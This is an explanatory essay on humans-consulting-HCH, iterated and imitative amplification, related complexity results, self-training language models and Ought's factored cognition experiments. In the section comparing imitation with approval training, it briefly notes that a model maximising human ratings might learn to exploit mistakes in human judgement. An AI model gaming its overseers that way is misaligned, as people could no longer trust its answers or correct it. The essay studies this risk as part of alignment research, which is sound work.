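Determining whether a logical formula is true can be very hard even though each step is easy. Suppose each variable is true or false and has "for all" or "there exists" in front of it. The formula "for all x, there exists y such that x and y differ" is true, because y can always take the opposite value. "There exists y such that, for all x, x and y differ" is false, because no single y differs from both values of x.

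With 20 variables, few people could see the answer at a glance, but a tree of people could find it if everyone followed these instructions:

1. If the formula has no variables left to fix, work out whether it is true and report the answer.
2. Otherwise, take the first variable. Ask one copy about the formula with this variable set to true, and another copy about the formula with it set to false.
3. If the variable had "for all" in front of it, answer "true" only if both copies did. If it had "there exists", answer "true" if at least one of them did.

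The top person fixes the first variable, two copies fix the second, four fix the third, and so on. After 20 levels, the 1,048,576 people at the bottom only have to evaluate a formula with every variable filled in. No one's task is hard, but at 15 minutes each, the whole tree of 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 people does about 60 years of round-the-clock work.

One tireless person could also do all of it alone, one branch at a time. They could throw away the details of each finished branch, so they would need notes only on the formulas between the top of the tree and their current place, and there are never more than 21 of those. Another variable would double the work to 120 years but add only one formula to the notes.

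PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length n of the question, such as n² or n³, however long the computation takes. Quantified formulas are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, because a computer can quickly translate any other problem in the class into one of them. The smaller class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Theoretical work on these schemes usually uses P to represent what one person can do, so the formula example shows that people limited to P can solve PSPACE problems together.

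### From PSPACE to EXP

Evan Hubinger compared several safety proposals in this way. He says a proposal "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that would make a perfectly trained model always answer correctly, even if the human cannot check the answer.

Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH used a chain of people instead of a branching tree. The chain simulates a Turing machine, a model of a computer with a long tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. Each person receives the whole tape, carries out one step and passes the new tape to the next person. For a problem in PSPACE, the tape stays short enough to fit in a message.

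This method fails for EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, because the machine may fill far more tape than anyone could read. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger's follow-up, has people ask questions such as "What symbol is under the head after step 5,000?" instead of writing out the tape. To answer, a person asks what was under the head after step 4,999, what was on either side of it, and what state the machine was in. The step number falls by one each time until it reaches zero, where everybody knows the answer. The questions stay short because even a step number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe fits on two lines.

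| System | What people can pass on | Hubinger's first result | Revised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of one person | – | P | P |
| Weak HCH | Short questions and answers | PSPACE | EXP |
| Strong HCH | Text with pointers | R | R |

R contains every yes-or-no problem that some computer program can always solve in a finite time. Strong HCH can solve all of these problems by simulating a Turing machine. It stores the machine's tape behind pointers, so each person handles one symbol without reading the rest.

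The follow-up is consistent with the first result, which was only a lower bound, because EXP includes everything in PSPACE. It also strengthens the claim that a tree can outdo its members. Mathematicians proved long ago that EXP contains problems outside P, but the same claim about PSPACE was widely believed and still unproven when Hubinger wrote.

### Where real people differ from the model

Complexity classes describe how the work grows as problems get larger, but people also have fixed limits. Sorting a list is in P, yet nobody can sort a trillion names in 15 minutes. People can also solve small examples of problems that probably lie outside P. Treating a human as a machine that can do everything in P therefore overstates human ability in some cases and understates it in others, so the results are better read as an account of how delegation can add ability than as a forecast.

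The trees can also be extremely large. In Hubinger's strategy for EXP, a question about one step leads to two or three questions about the step before. Tracing a computation of only 100 steps would take more than 10³⁰ people if each copy asked every question afresh, though one person could do it with a pencil in an afternoon. There are only about 10,000 different questions, so saving and reusing answers, which Ought calls caching, would remove nearly all of the work.

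The proofs also require everyone to follow the strategy without mistakes. If each person in the formula example makes a mistake once in a million tasks, the probability that none of the 2,097,151 people makes one is about 12%. Some mistakes would be harmless, because a wrong "false" does not matter to someone who needs only one "true" and has received it from the other copy. But a mistake by the person at the top always makes the final answer wrong, and a mistake lower down can too if the people who use that person's answer are not careful.

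Asking several copies the same question and taking the majority answer would remove most mistakes that vary from copy to copy, as it does for chess models. Zhu lists this kind of "reliability amplification" among the requirements of Christiano's wider plan. But copies of the same person are likely to share blind spots, which a vote cannot remove. Ought suggests leaving old work open to revision, so that a later worker can correct an answer and have the people who relied on it recheck their own.

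### Is there a threshold?

Being able to carry out any computation is different from knowing which one to carry out. A large enough group of patient clerks could run the chess engine Stockfish by hand and beat the world champion without knowing how to play, but someone would first have to give them the program. In HCH, the copies have to come up with the program themselves.

An unlimited tree could do this by brute force if people can recognise a correct answer. For example, the copies could check every possible proof in order of length until they found one that worked. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters to check. And for questions such as which economic policy would work best over 50 years, nobody may be able to recognise the right answer. So the harder question is whether people can reason their way to good answers by gradually understanding more.

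In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some effective kinds of reasoning are fundamentally beyond human understanding. One possible answer is that reasoners above some threshold of ability can, with enough consultation, eventually reach any answer that reasoning can reach, while those below it stall. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks chimpanzees fall below this threshold and most humans past some level of intelligence are above it.

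A relay with notes shows how a small difference in ability could matter this much. Suppose each person in turn moves the notes one step forward with probability p, and otherwise moves them one step back unless they are already at the start. If p is 51%, the notes advance about 20,000 steps over a million turns and keep advancing with more turns. If p is 49%, they settle at an average of about 25 steps from the start, however many people take a turn. Real research is less regular, but a group whose members damage the notes slightly more often than they improve them will not get far by adding members.

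Zhu argues that people underestimate what very long reflection could achieve. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, a guess based on the time and people that mathematics has needed so far. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 140 and 160 and between 120 and 140. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in

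2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the ratio is always finite. If the ratio stayed at 100 at every lower level of ability, a chimpanzee would also succeed eventually, which contradicts Christiano's view of chimpanzees. Extra time must stop making up for the difference at some level of ability, and the calculation gives no reason to think that this level is below 120.

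People disagree about much smaller trees as well. A commenter asked Christiano what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That comes to 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that, with pointers, such a tree might go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, depending on the person, but said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is not long enough to become fluent in calculus.

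### A person as a lookup table

This objection gets stronger as the time limit gets shorter. Someone with 15 minutes can read perhaps 30,000 characters. There are finitely many texts of that length, so one could in principle replace the person with an enormous table that lists every possible question and the reply they would give. (If their replies were partly random, the table would list probabilities.) HCH would then consist of repeated lookups in the same fixed table.

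The table never learns, because each copy of Hugh starts in the same state, with the same knowledge and habits, and forgets everything when the time is up. The copies have to pass on anything they discover in messages that a new copy can understand within 15 minutes. Steven Byrnes raised much the same problem for language models with fixed weights. The problem is less serious if each copy of Hugh has a year, which is enough time to learn the subject before trying to add to it.

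Zhu considers a similar case, in which Hugh has to design a rocket but knows no calculus. Zhu thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH. Knowledge would build up in shared memory, and the people would act as workers in a larger system, "much like ants in an ant colony". Perhaps no individual in the tree would understand the rocket. Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

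However, a finite table does not by itself impose a ceiling on the whole system. A Turing machine's rules are also a finite table, and a few dozen entries are enough for a machine that can run any program, given unlimited tape. Ought makes the same point about people who can use pointers, since each of them could carry out one step of such a machine. The system's performance depends on whether the table contains good enough replies to questions such as "What should we try next?" The less time people have, the fewer such replies it will contain, and with one second each, most people could not finish reading the question.

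One reason to accept small tables anyway is that when each person sees only short messages from a limited set, developers can check more of the possible replies in advance, and an attacker has fewer ways to make a person behave badly. But a limit this strict keeps people from using skills that depend on seeing the whole situation.

### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far outperform people. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans are smarter than other animals.

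HCH is mainly a collective, but its definition also gives it unlimited speed, because every answer arrives instantly. Real copies would take time, and adding more of them helps only with work that they can do at the same moment. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share s of a task consists of steps that have to follow one another, and N workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish the task faster than one worker by a factor of

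1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project would take one person ten years, including one year of steps that each depend on the previous step. Ten copies could finish it in 1.9 years and a thousand copies in just over one year, but no number of copies could do it in less than a year.

The formula problem suits a collective very well because each person can ask both of their questions at once. The work passes through 21 levels of 15 minutes each, so 2,097,151 people can do 60 years of work in five and a quarter hours. In Hubinger's chain for PSPACE, by contrast, nobody can begin until the previous person has finished. A chain of a million 15-minute steps takes more than 28 years whether one person does all of it or a million people do one step each. Copies that ran 1,000 times faster would finish in about ten days.

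Christiano's ten-level tree would take only ten days if everyone could ask all ten of their questions at once. If each question depended on the answer to the previous one at every level, no two people would ever work at the same time, and the tree would take the full three million years. Learning a subject is often closer to the second case, because having a hundred people learn one chapter each doesn't enable anyone to understand the book.

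One copy running 1,000 times faster could therefore replace a thousand ordinary copies by doing their jobs in turn, if it had room for all their notes. But a thousand ordinary copies could not replace the fast one on work that is a single chain of thought.

Christiano's threshold determines whether speed and number together can replace quality. If people are above it, a large and fast enough tree could eventually reach any conclusion that a quality superintelligence could reach by reasoning, though it might need two billion years of work for something the other system works out in an afternoon. If people are below it, a tree of any size would be unable to reach some of those conclusions.

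## Can imitative amplification train a model beyond its human overseer?

Imitative amplification tries to train a model to give the answers that HCH would give. In each round of training, the model learns to copy a human who is using the previous version of the model as an assistant.

### How a round works

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeats three steps:

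1. A human receives a question, puts smaller questions to the current model, reads the replies and writes an answer.
2. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the same answer when it sees only the original question.
3. The human gets the new model as an assistant, and the next round begins.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If the replies are 6 million people, two pineapples and one week, the answer is 6,000,000 × 2 / 52, or about 230,000. The model then learns to give that answer in one step. In the next round, a person estimating the figure for all of Scandinavia can ask the model about Denmark and work on the rest.

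The model's replies are useless at first, so the human effectively works alone, and the first trained model, M₁, copies one unaided person. M₂ copies a person who can consult M₁, and M₃ copies a person who can consult M₂. If every copy is perfect, Mₙ answers as a tree of people n levels deep would. Once the tree is deep enough for a question, adding levels doesn't change the answer, and the model satisfies M = Amp(M). This equation defines HCH, in which a person consults something that answers exactly as that person would with the same help.

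A model that perfectly copies its demonstrator still earns only the same reward as the demonstrator. But from the second round on, the demonstrator is a person helped by the previous round's model, so the limit can rise even though the model only copies.

No one could split millions of training questions into smaller ones and combine the replies, so *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) adds a second model that learns to predict how the human would do both. This second model then produces most of the training data.

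### Copying answers or earning approval

In approval-based amplification, the model proposes an answer, a human who can consult the model rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Because judging an answer is often easier than demonstrating one, this method might produce a more capable model than imitation would.

Hubinger has argued for imitation over approval training on safety grounds. Perfect imitation leads to a tree of people, and we can reason about them and how they interact. Perfect approval training leads to a tree in which people alternate with models that maximize human ratings, and such a model might learn to exploit mistakes in human judgement. The human could write an answer first and then rate how closely the model's answer matches it, which would turn the method back into imitation. Hubinger doubts this would work, because the human still sees the model's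 answer and could be swayed by it.

Christiano and colleagues, who developed the idea, suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the assisted human and train the model to score well on it, rather than train it to imitate. According to a commenter who had discussed the matter with Christiano by email, Christiano saw a big problem with imitation once the assisted human becomes more capable than anything the model can represent. The model's closest imitation may then be a bad one, like the robot that imitates block stacking by knocking the blocks over. The commenter suggested that the human could simplify their answers until the model could learn them, as a teacher does with a child.

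### The same loop in a board game

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used a similar loop, called expert iteration, to learn Hex. Two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. The "expert" is a search program that simulates 10,000 continuations before each move. The "apprentice" is a network that learns to copy the search and then guides the next one. AlphaGo Zero learned Go with an independently developed version of the same method.

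Anthony and colleagues measured both imitation and amplification. Without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so copying lost almost nothing. Search with the network inside it won 97% of its games against the plain search. Adding the network made the search about half as fast, but giving the plain search twice as many simulations raised its win rate to only 56%. Extra computation therefore explains little of the improvement. Later apprentice networks comfortably beat earlier expert searches.

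Training a network to imitate the search well took some care. In earlier research on Atari games, a network trained on 800,000 search decisions performed well below the search. In Hex, a network trained on how the search divided its simulations among the possible moves was about 50 rating points stronger than one trained only on the chosen move, although both predicted the search's moves about equally well. Adding positions from the apprentice network's own play, as DAgger does, gained another 120 points.

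The analogy between game search and human consultation breaks down because their improvements come from different sources. A Hex search plays its simulated games to the end, and the rules determine who won, so each search adds information that the network did not have. Each new version of AlphaGo Zero also had to beat the previous one before replacing it. A person who splits up a question has no win or loss to check against. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference from expert iteration is that a good answer is defined only implicitly, by how the person divides the question and combines the replies. If a round makes the answers worse, there is no outside result that would reveal it.

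They accept this because they want to use the method where no score is available in time. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system, where each new piece of evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive. A person could ask copies of the model about costs, particular routes and groups of passengers each design would serve badly. Combining the replies involves value judgements, such as how much disruption a faster service is worth, and they hope the model will learn these along with the facts.

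### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, so they could check the model's answers. Each puzzle came with a description of up to 64 items, such as the points in a network or the definitions in a list.

| Puzzle | How to split it | Decompositions used |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after the same shuffle is repeated k times? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
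| What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Ask for the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Which label belongs to the group containing a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
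| What do the values of all codes matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two replies | 10,000 |

For example, to find where an item is after 13 shuffles, one asks where it is after 6, then where an item starting from that position would be after 6 more, and finally looks up the effect of the last shuffle directly.

A hand-written program took the human's place. Without the model's help, the program's method for the shuffling puzzle could handle only two or three shuffles. The trained model learned to handle up to 63 in one pass, without consulting anything, so it clearly outperformed the unaided overseer it learned from. The model could also find its own shortcuts, because it was trained to copy only the final answers and not the steps.

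Christiano and colleagues compared this with training the same kind of model on correct answers. Amplification was at worst modestly slower and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only the decompositions counted in the table, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. If the same holds for harder tasks, teaching a model to break up problems could take people far less work than solving enough problems for it to copy.

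But the program's decompositions were all reliable, and real questions rarely come with a reliable method for breaking them down. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn people's messier decompositions. They also began with a set of training questions broad enough to include all the smaller questions the program would generate, and somebody would have to build such a set for a real task.

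### When does ability grow?

Anthony and colleagues note that progress in expert iteration depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how close the next apprentice comes to the expert. A simple model makes the condition explicit. Suppose that consultation multiplies ability by a, and that the copy keeps a fraction d of the result. Ability after n rounds is then

Aₙ = (ad)ⁿ A₀

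which grows only if ad is greater than 1.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the collaboration does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of the model together do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from them. In this simple mathematical model, ability grows only if copying keeps more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of it each round. If copying keeps 95%, ability increases about ninefold in 50 rounds. If it keeps 90%, ability falls by 1% each round. The decline eventually stops because the human can ignore a bad assistant, which leaves the AI slightly worse than one unaided person.

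The number a cannot stay constant either, because HCH gains nothing from another round of consultation. It has to fall to 1 as the model approaches HCH's ability. Suppose a falls linearly from 1.5 for a very weak model to 1 at HCH's ability. If d is 0.9, progress stops where a is 1/0.9, at 78% of HCH's ability. If d is 0.6, the model never improves, because even 1.5 × 0.6 is less than 1. Imperfect copying can therefore leave the model well short of HCH, however many rounds it goes through.

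Consultation also helps less when the replies are unreliable. In the shuffling puzzle, each doubling of the number of shuffles requires two correct replies. Suppose that copying introduces an error 1% of the time and nothing corrects it. The model is then right 99% of the time for two or three shuffles, 97% (0.99³) for four to seven, and 73% (0.99³¹) for 32 to 63. After five more doublings, it would almost never be right. With a copying error of 0.1%, it would still be right 97% of the time for 32 to 63 shuffles. In the experiments, the model was always less accurate than the assisted answers it copied, but the error rate evidently stayed low enough for the method to work.

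How much of a method's performance a model keeps when it is trained to copy the results seems to vary greatly with the method. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to directly give answers that the models had first reached through several steps. One of the methods they copied was branch-solve-merge, in which a model splits a problem, solves the parts separately and merges the results. According to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models*, the training worked at least partly, but it failed for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning.

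*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. The models were trained on worked solutions to puzzles that require trying possibilities and backing out of dead ends. They reproduced the training examples almost perfectly but solved just 1% to 7% of new puzzles, apparently because they had learned what a solution looks like but not how to search for one.

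In *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024), small models that learned only to split questions kept most of the larger model's performance, while learning to solve the parts caused a considerable decline. This is encouraging for training a model to predict the human's part in amplification, but less so for training the main model, which also has to learn the solutions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to the plan is largely about d. He expects that copies of a person faithful enough to do vast amounts of work together will arrive far too late, and that imperfect copies would be dangerous at that scale.

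### Language models that learn from their own extra effort

The closest things to a full-scale trial use language models with no human in the loop. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes a training method the company calls "iterated distillation and amplification". Amplification here means letting the model use more computation, for instance by writing out its reasoning, checking its answers or sampling several of them. Training then builds the improved performance into the weights, and the cycle repeats. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends the method to a 671-billion-parameter model, which matched the performance of the then-current DeepSeek R1 with 60% shorter reasoning. This is consistent with the model having absorbed some results of its earlier reasoning.

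However, the models started from strong networks that other companies had trained, and they were still weaker than the best closed models of 2025. The European Open Source AI Index found neither training code nor fine-tuning data for the later version 2.1, so outsiders can't tell how much each round added or whether the gains were shrinking.

Voting is a simpler form of amplification. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 64 times and used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched the most common one. The model trained on the test problems but never saw the correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

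Zuo and colleagues describe the original model's majority-vote accuracy as the limit for older methods, which fine-tuned a model on the solutions its votes selected. Their models exceeded that limit because the votes improved as the model did. But the gains depended on the subject. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Voting also shows how *a* can fall to 1 too early. Once a model gives the same answer every time, another vote changes nothing, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on majority votes roughly doubled performance at its peak, but longer training could make it collapse. Stopping early could prevent the collapse, but the researchers chose when to stop by using a small set of problems with known answers, which brings back the outside score that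 amplification is supposed to do without. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging a model to vary its answers, without favouring any of them, can stop the correct answer from disappearing but cannot overturn a wrong majority.

A human who consults the model might notice such a mistake, which is one reason to keep a person in the loop, but none of these systems tests whether a human would. *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025) still listed iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

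### Who finds better ways to split a question?

People already break up difficult questions when they evaluate them. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* argues that the hard part is therefore describing how to break them up. The researchers did this in advance in the 2018 experiments, but in imitative amplification the human has to do it, and the model learns whatever methods the human uses.

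In a discussion of Hubinger's case for imitation, William Saunders worried that imitation might not be enough. The human can ask the model how best to split a question, but the model will answer as a human with help would. Finding better methods than people use might require generating many proposals and choosing the one the assisted human rates highest. Selecting for approval in this way would bring back the risk of answers that exploit the judge. Saunders wanted to use imitation as far as possible and approval only where necessary, but he suspected that many problems would require approval.

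A closely related objection is that people limited to short messages might manage complex tasks only by carrying out arbitrary computer programs step by step. Hubinger replied that if we tell them not to do this, the objection is about competitiveness, not safety, and saw many valid reasons to think HCH would be uncompetitive. Another commenter pointed out that safety is trivial without some required level of ability, since everyone in the tree could be told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger called this a good point and restated the claim, saying that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than to have bad aims.

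This argument supports trusting the system's motives but leaves open whether a ceiling would keep it from doing enough. Hubinger also suggested a compromise, in which developers first train a model to imitate HCH and then use it as the judge for a system trained by debate. The final system could find answers that HCH would not have produced, but it would no longer be an imitator.

Saunders's worry does not rule out every kind of search. The 2018 method for finding the shortest route already included a small search, which took two candidates for the first step, used the model to judge which was closer to the destination, and kept that one. This worked without an outside score on whole routes because the program could look up whether two points were neighbours, which grounded the distances in facts. A search over economic policies would have far fewer facts to ground it.

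Where answers are easy to check, a model can learn by trial and error to split questions into subquestions. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for splitting questions in ways that help a second model reach the correct answer. The resulting subquestions then guide the training of a third model. This could produce ways of splitting questions that no person would have thought of, but it requires the correct answers, so it does not help with the questions for which Christiano and colleagues designed amplification. For those questions, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is still an open problem which tasks people can usefully split and how to keep the original aim intact when they do.

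## What have people achieved when one task was split among many?

Imitative amplification trains a model to answer as a person assisted by copies of the model would, so its ceiling depends on how much people can do when they divide a problem among themselves. Researchers can study this without training a model, and in 2018 and 2019 Ought did so by having people play the parts of the copies. Ought called the idea factored cognition, which means solving a problem by splitting it into small tasks for workers who each see little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains why the tasks had to be small. A model needs examples to learn from, and recording people as they took explicit steps in narrow contexts was the only concrete way Ought knew to turn thought into examples.

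### Ten minutes per programmer

Buck Shlegeris, who later worked on the 2018 puzzle experiments, proposed a game called relay programming on the blog bshlgrs (2017). The first player gets ten minutes on a hard programming problem, then sends notes to a second player, who also gets ten minutes, and so on until somebody solves it. Shlegeris did not know how much slower this would be than working alone, but it seemed impossible with ten-second turns and much easier with two-week turns.

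Ought ran the relay game from September to November 2018. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers volunteered to work on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that require some code. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for the program. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays took 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four of the 40.

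Some failures were near misses. On one problem, 13 turns produced an answer that was off by a hundred-millionth. The longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, probably failed because of a bug in a single line of code. Nobody could find the bug in ten minutes, so every later player built on it.

One player recalled finding ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending a few turns entirely on reading. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which takes about ten minutes and requires no understanding of the rest of the task.

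The relays probably did worse than a typical member would have done alone, but nobody ran that comparison properly. Ought's organisers say that some players could not have solved these problems even with unlimited time. Most players also took only a few turns, and they needed several to learn that the best use of a ten-minute turn is often to tidy up for the next person. Goldhaber, who led the project, later thought it provided little evidence about factored cognition.

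### Trees of questions

Ought's web app Mosaic came closer to HCH. Each participant saw one question and could pass subquestions to others, but did not see the rest of the question tree. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds per task.

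According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split among a group, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. But Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that the sessions had reached the difficult part. It also decided to limit how much people could read and write rather than how long they had, because 90-second turns made them frantic.

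In March 2019, Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. There is also little point in rebuilding experts' skill from small pieces if they can already produce good answers.

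Another reason is that a demonstration shows a model what to do, but not which departures are harmless if the model cannot copy it exactly. The model can learn this from evaluations, because they can serve as a reward. Ought had thus moved from imitative amplification towards amplification that trains on approval.

In the first evaluation experiments, a judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was right. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to get the judge to pick the wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, but the experts gave competing answers to each, and a new judge had to choose between them. The judges could be sure only of quotations, because the experts could not lie about what the text said.

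One of these trees ran for more than two months without reaching an answer. In that time, 22 people worked on 195 assignments from 42 subquestions. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but the ones they found mostly depended on the rules of the game and the type of text. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

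The next experiment, which Ought reported in January 2020, used fixed arguments instead of open-ended questioning:

1. An expert reads a whole film review and writes a claim about it, which the expert must be at least 90% sure is true or at least 90% sure is false.
2. The expert builds an argument for the claim, whether or not it is true. At depth 1, quotations support the claim directly. At depth 2, they support subclaims, which in turn support the claim.
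3. A second expert picks quotations that undermine each step.
4. Judges who have seen neither the review nor the rest of the argument each look at one step. They state how likely its conclusion is, assuming that the subclaims or quotations below it are correct.

At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. The experts wrote 51 arguments, and 49 of them received at least four judgements on every step. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them on the depth-2 versions, which averaged 4.2 steps per argument.

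Ought turned these judgements into a verdict by choosing a percentile and a threshold. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step would be rejected under a threshold of 23%. Ought rejected the whole claim if any step was rejected.

This rule makes it hard for a false claim to pass, which was Ought's main concern, but it also makes a true claim less likely to pass the more steps its argument has. Suppose judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. A true claim with four sound steps passes 66% of the time, and one with 20 passes 12% of the time. For the 20-step claim to pass 66% of the time, judges would have to accept about 98% of sound steps.

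Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The arguments therefore helped, but the improvement from depth 1 to depth 2 amounts to one more correct verdict, and Ought says that its results do not show whether the two differ. All three accuracies are also somewhat flattering, because Ought fitted the settings to the same arguments it was scoring. Other settings gave worse results at depth 2:

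| Percentile | Threshold | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, even when it supported a false claim. The 1st percentile is almost the lowest judgement, so using it meant one sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. This worked better here than using the median. Voting removes scattered errors, as it does for copies of chess players, but not a shared tendency to be too trusting.

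### Where the judges went wrong

Ought studied the errors at the middle setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. Judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of the nine, they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight the steps were too complex. For example, one argument claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation stated what was missing.

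Missing context caused similar trouble. Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that one of the activists was a college graduate and that the words were insults. But this evidence was spread over several thousand characters, and a rebuttal quotation could contain only about 200.

Judges also rejected 12 true claims. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit in a small tree. For example, a whole paragraph can make clear that a reviewer likes a film even though no single sentence does. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence but had not tried them.

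The experiment tested how well people judge an argument much more than how well they solve a problem. The experts had read the review, decided what to claim, found the evidence and divided the argument into steps before any judge saw it. In HCH, the people in the tree would have to do all of that themselves. The experts' opinions also served as the correct answers, so a perfect score would have meant only that the judges agreed with someone who had read a one-page review. The group did better than a judge with no evidence, but it could not have outperformed an expert under this scoring.

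### What Ought did next

In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the computer engineer Wei Dai said the results were not very conclusive and asked why no further updates had followed. Ought had ended the evaluation experiments in late 2019 and begun building Elicit, which was at first a forecasting tool. Ought's announcement does not give a reason for stopping the experiments.

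In *AMA Ought*, a question-and-answer session held in August 2022, Ought's staff explained why they kept building a product. They said that their approach needed people who cared about good reasoning and wanted to use it on hard problems, and that a product provided faster feedback. While working on forecasts, they had found that the background research was often the main difficulty, so they turned Elicit into a research assistant. Elicit still broke reasoning into small steps, but language models now carried them out. For instance, to find out whether a study was double-blind, one model might check whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo.

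### Short writing tasks for paid workers

Crowdsourcing research offers some evidence from workers with even less training. In 2011, Aniket Kittur and colleagues described CrowdForge, a system in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote encyclopedia articles in pieces. One worker wrote an outline, others each found a fact for one section, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated the results somewhat higher than articles by single workers and about the same as an article from Simple English Wikipedia. The groups apparently wrote better articles than their average member would have alone, but not clearly better than a volunteer who could write the whole article.

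Soylent, a word-processor add-on that Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented in 2010, divided editing differently. Some workers marked passages that needed attention, others suggested changes, and others voted on the suggestions. The vote was included because individual workers were often careless or introduced new mistakes. Both systems handled writing that a competent person can do alone, so they show that short tasks can be combined to do ordinary work, but not whether this method can achieve more than such a person could.

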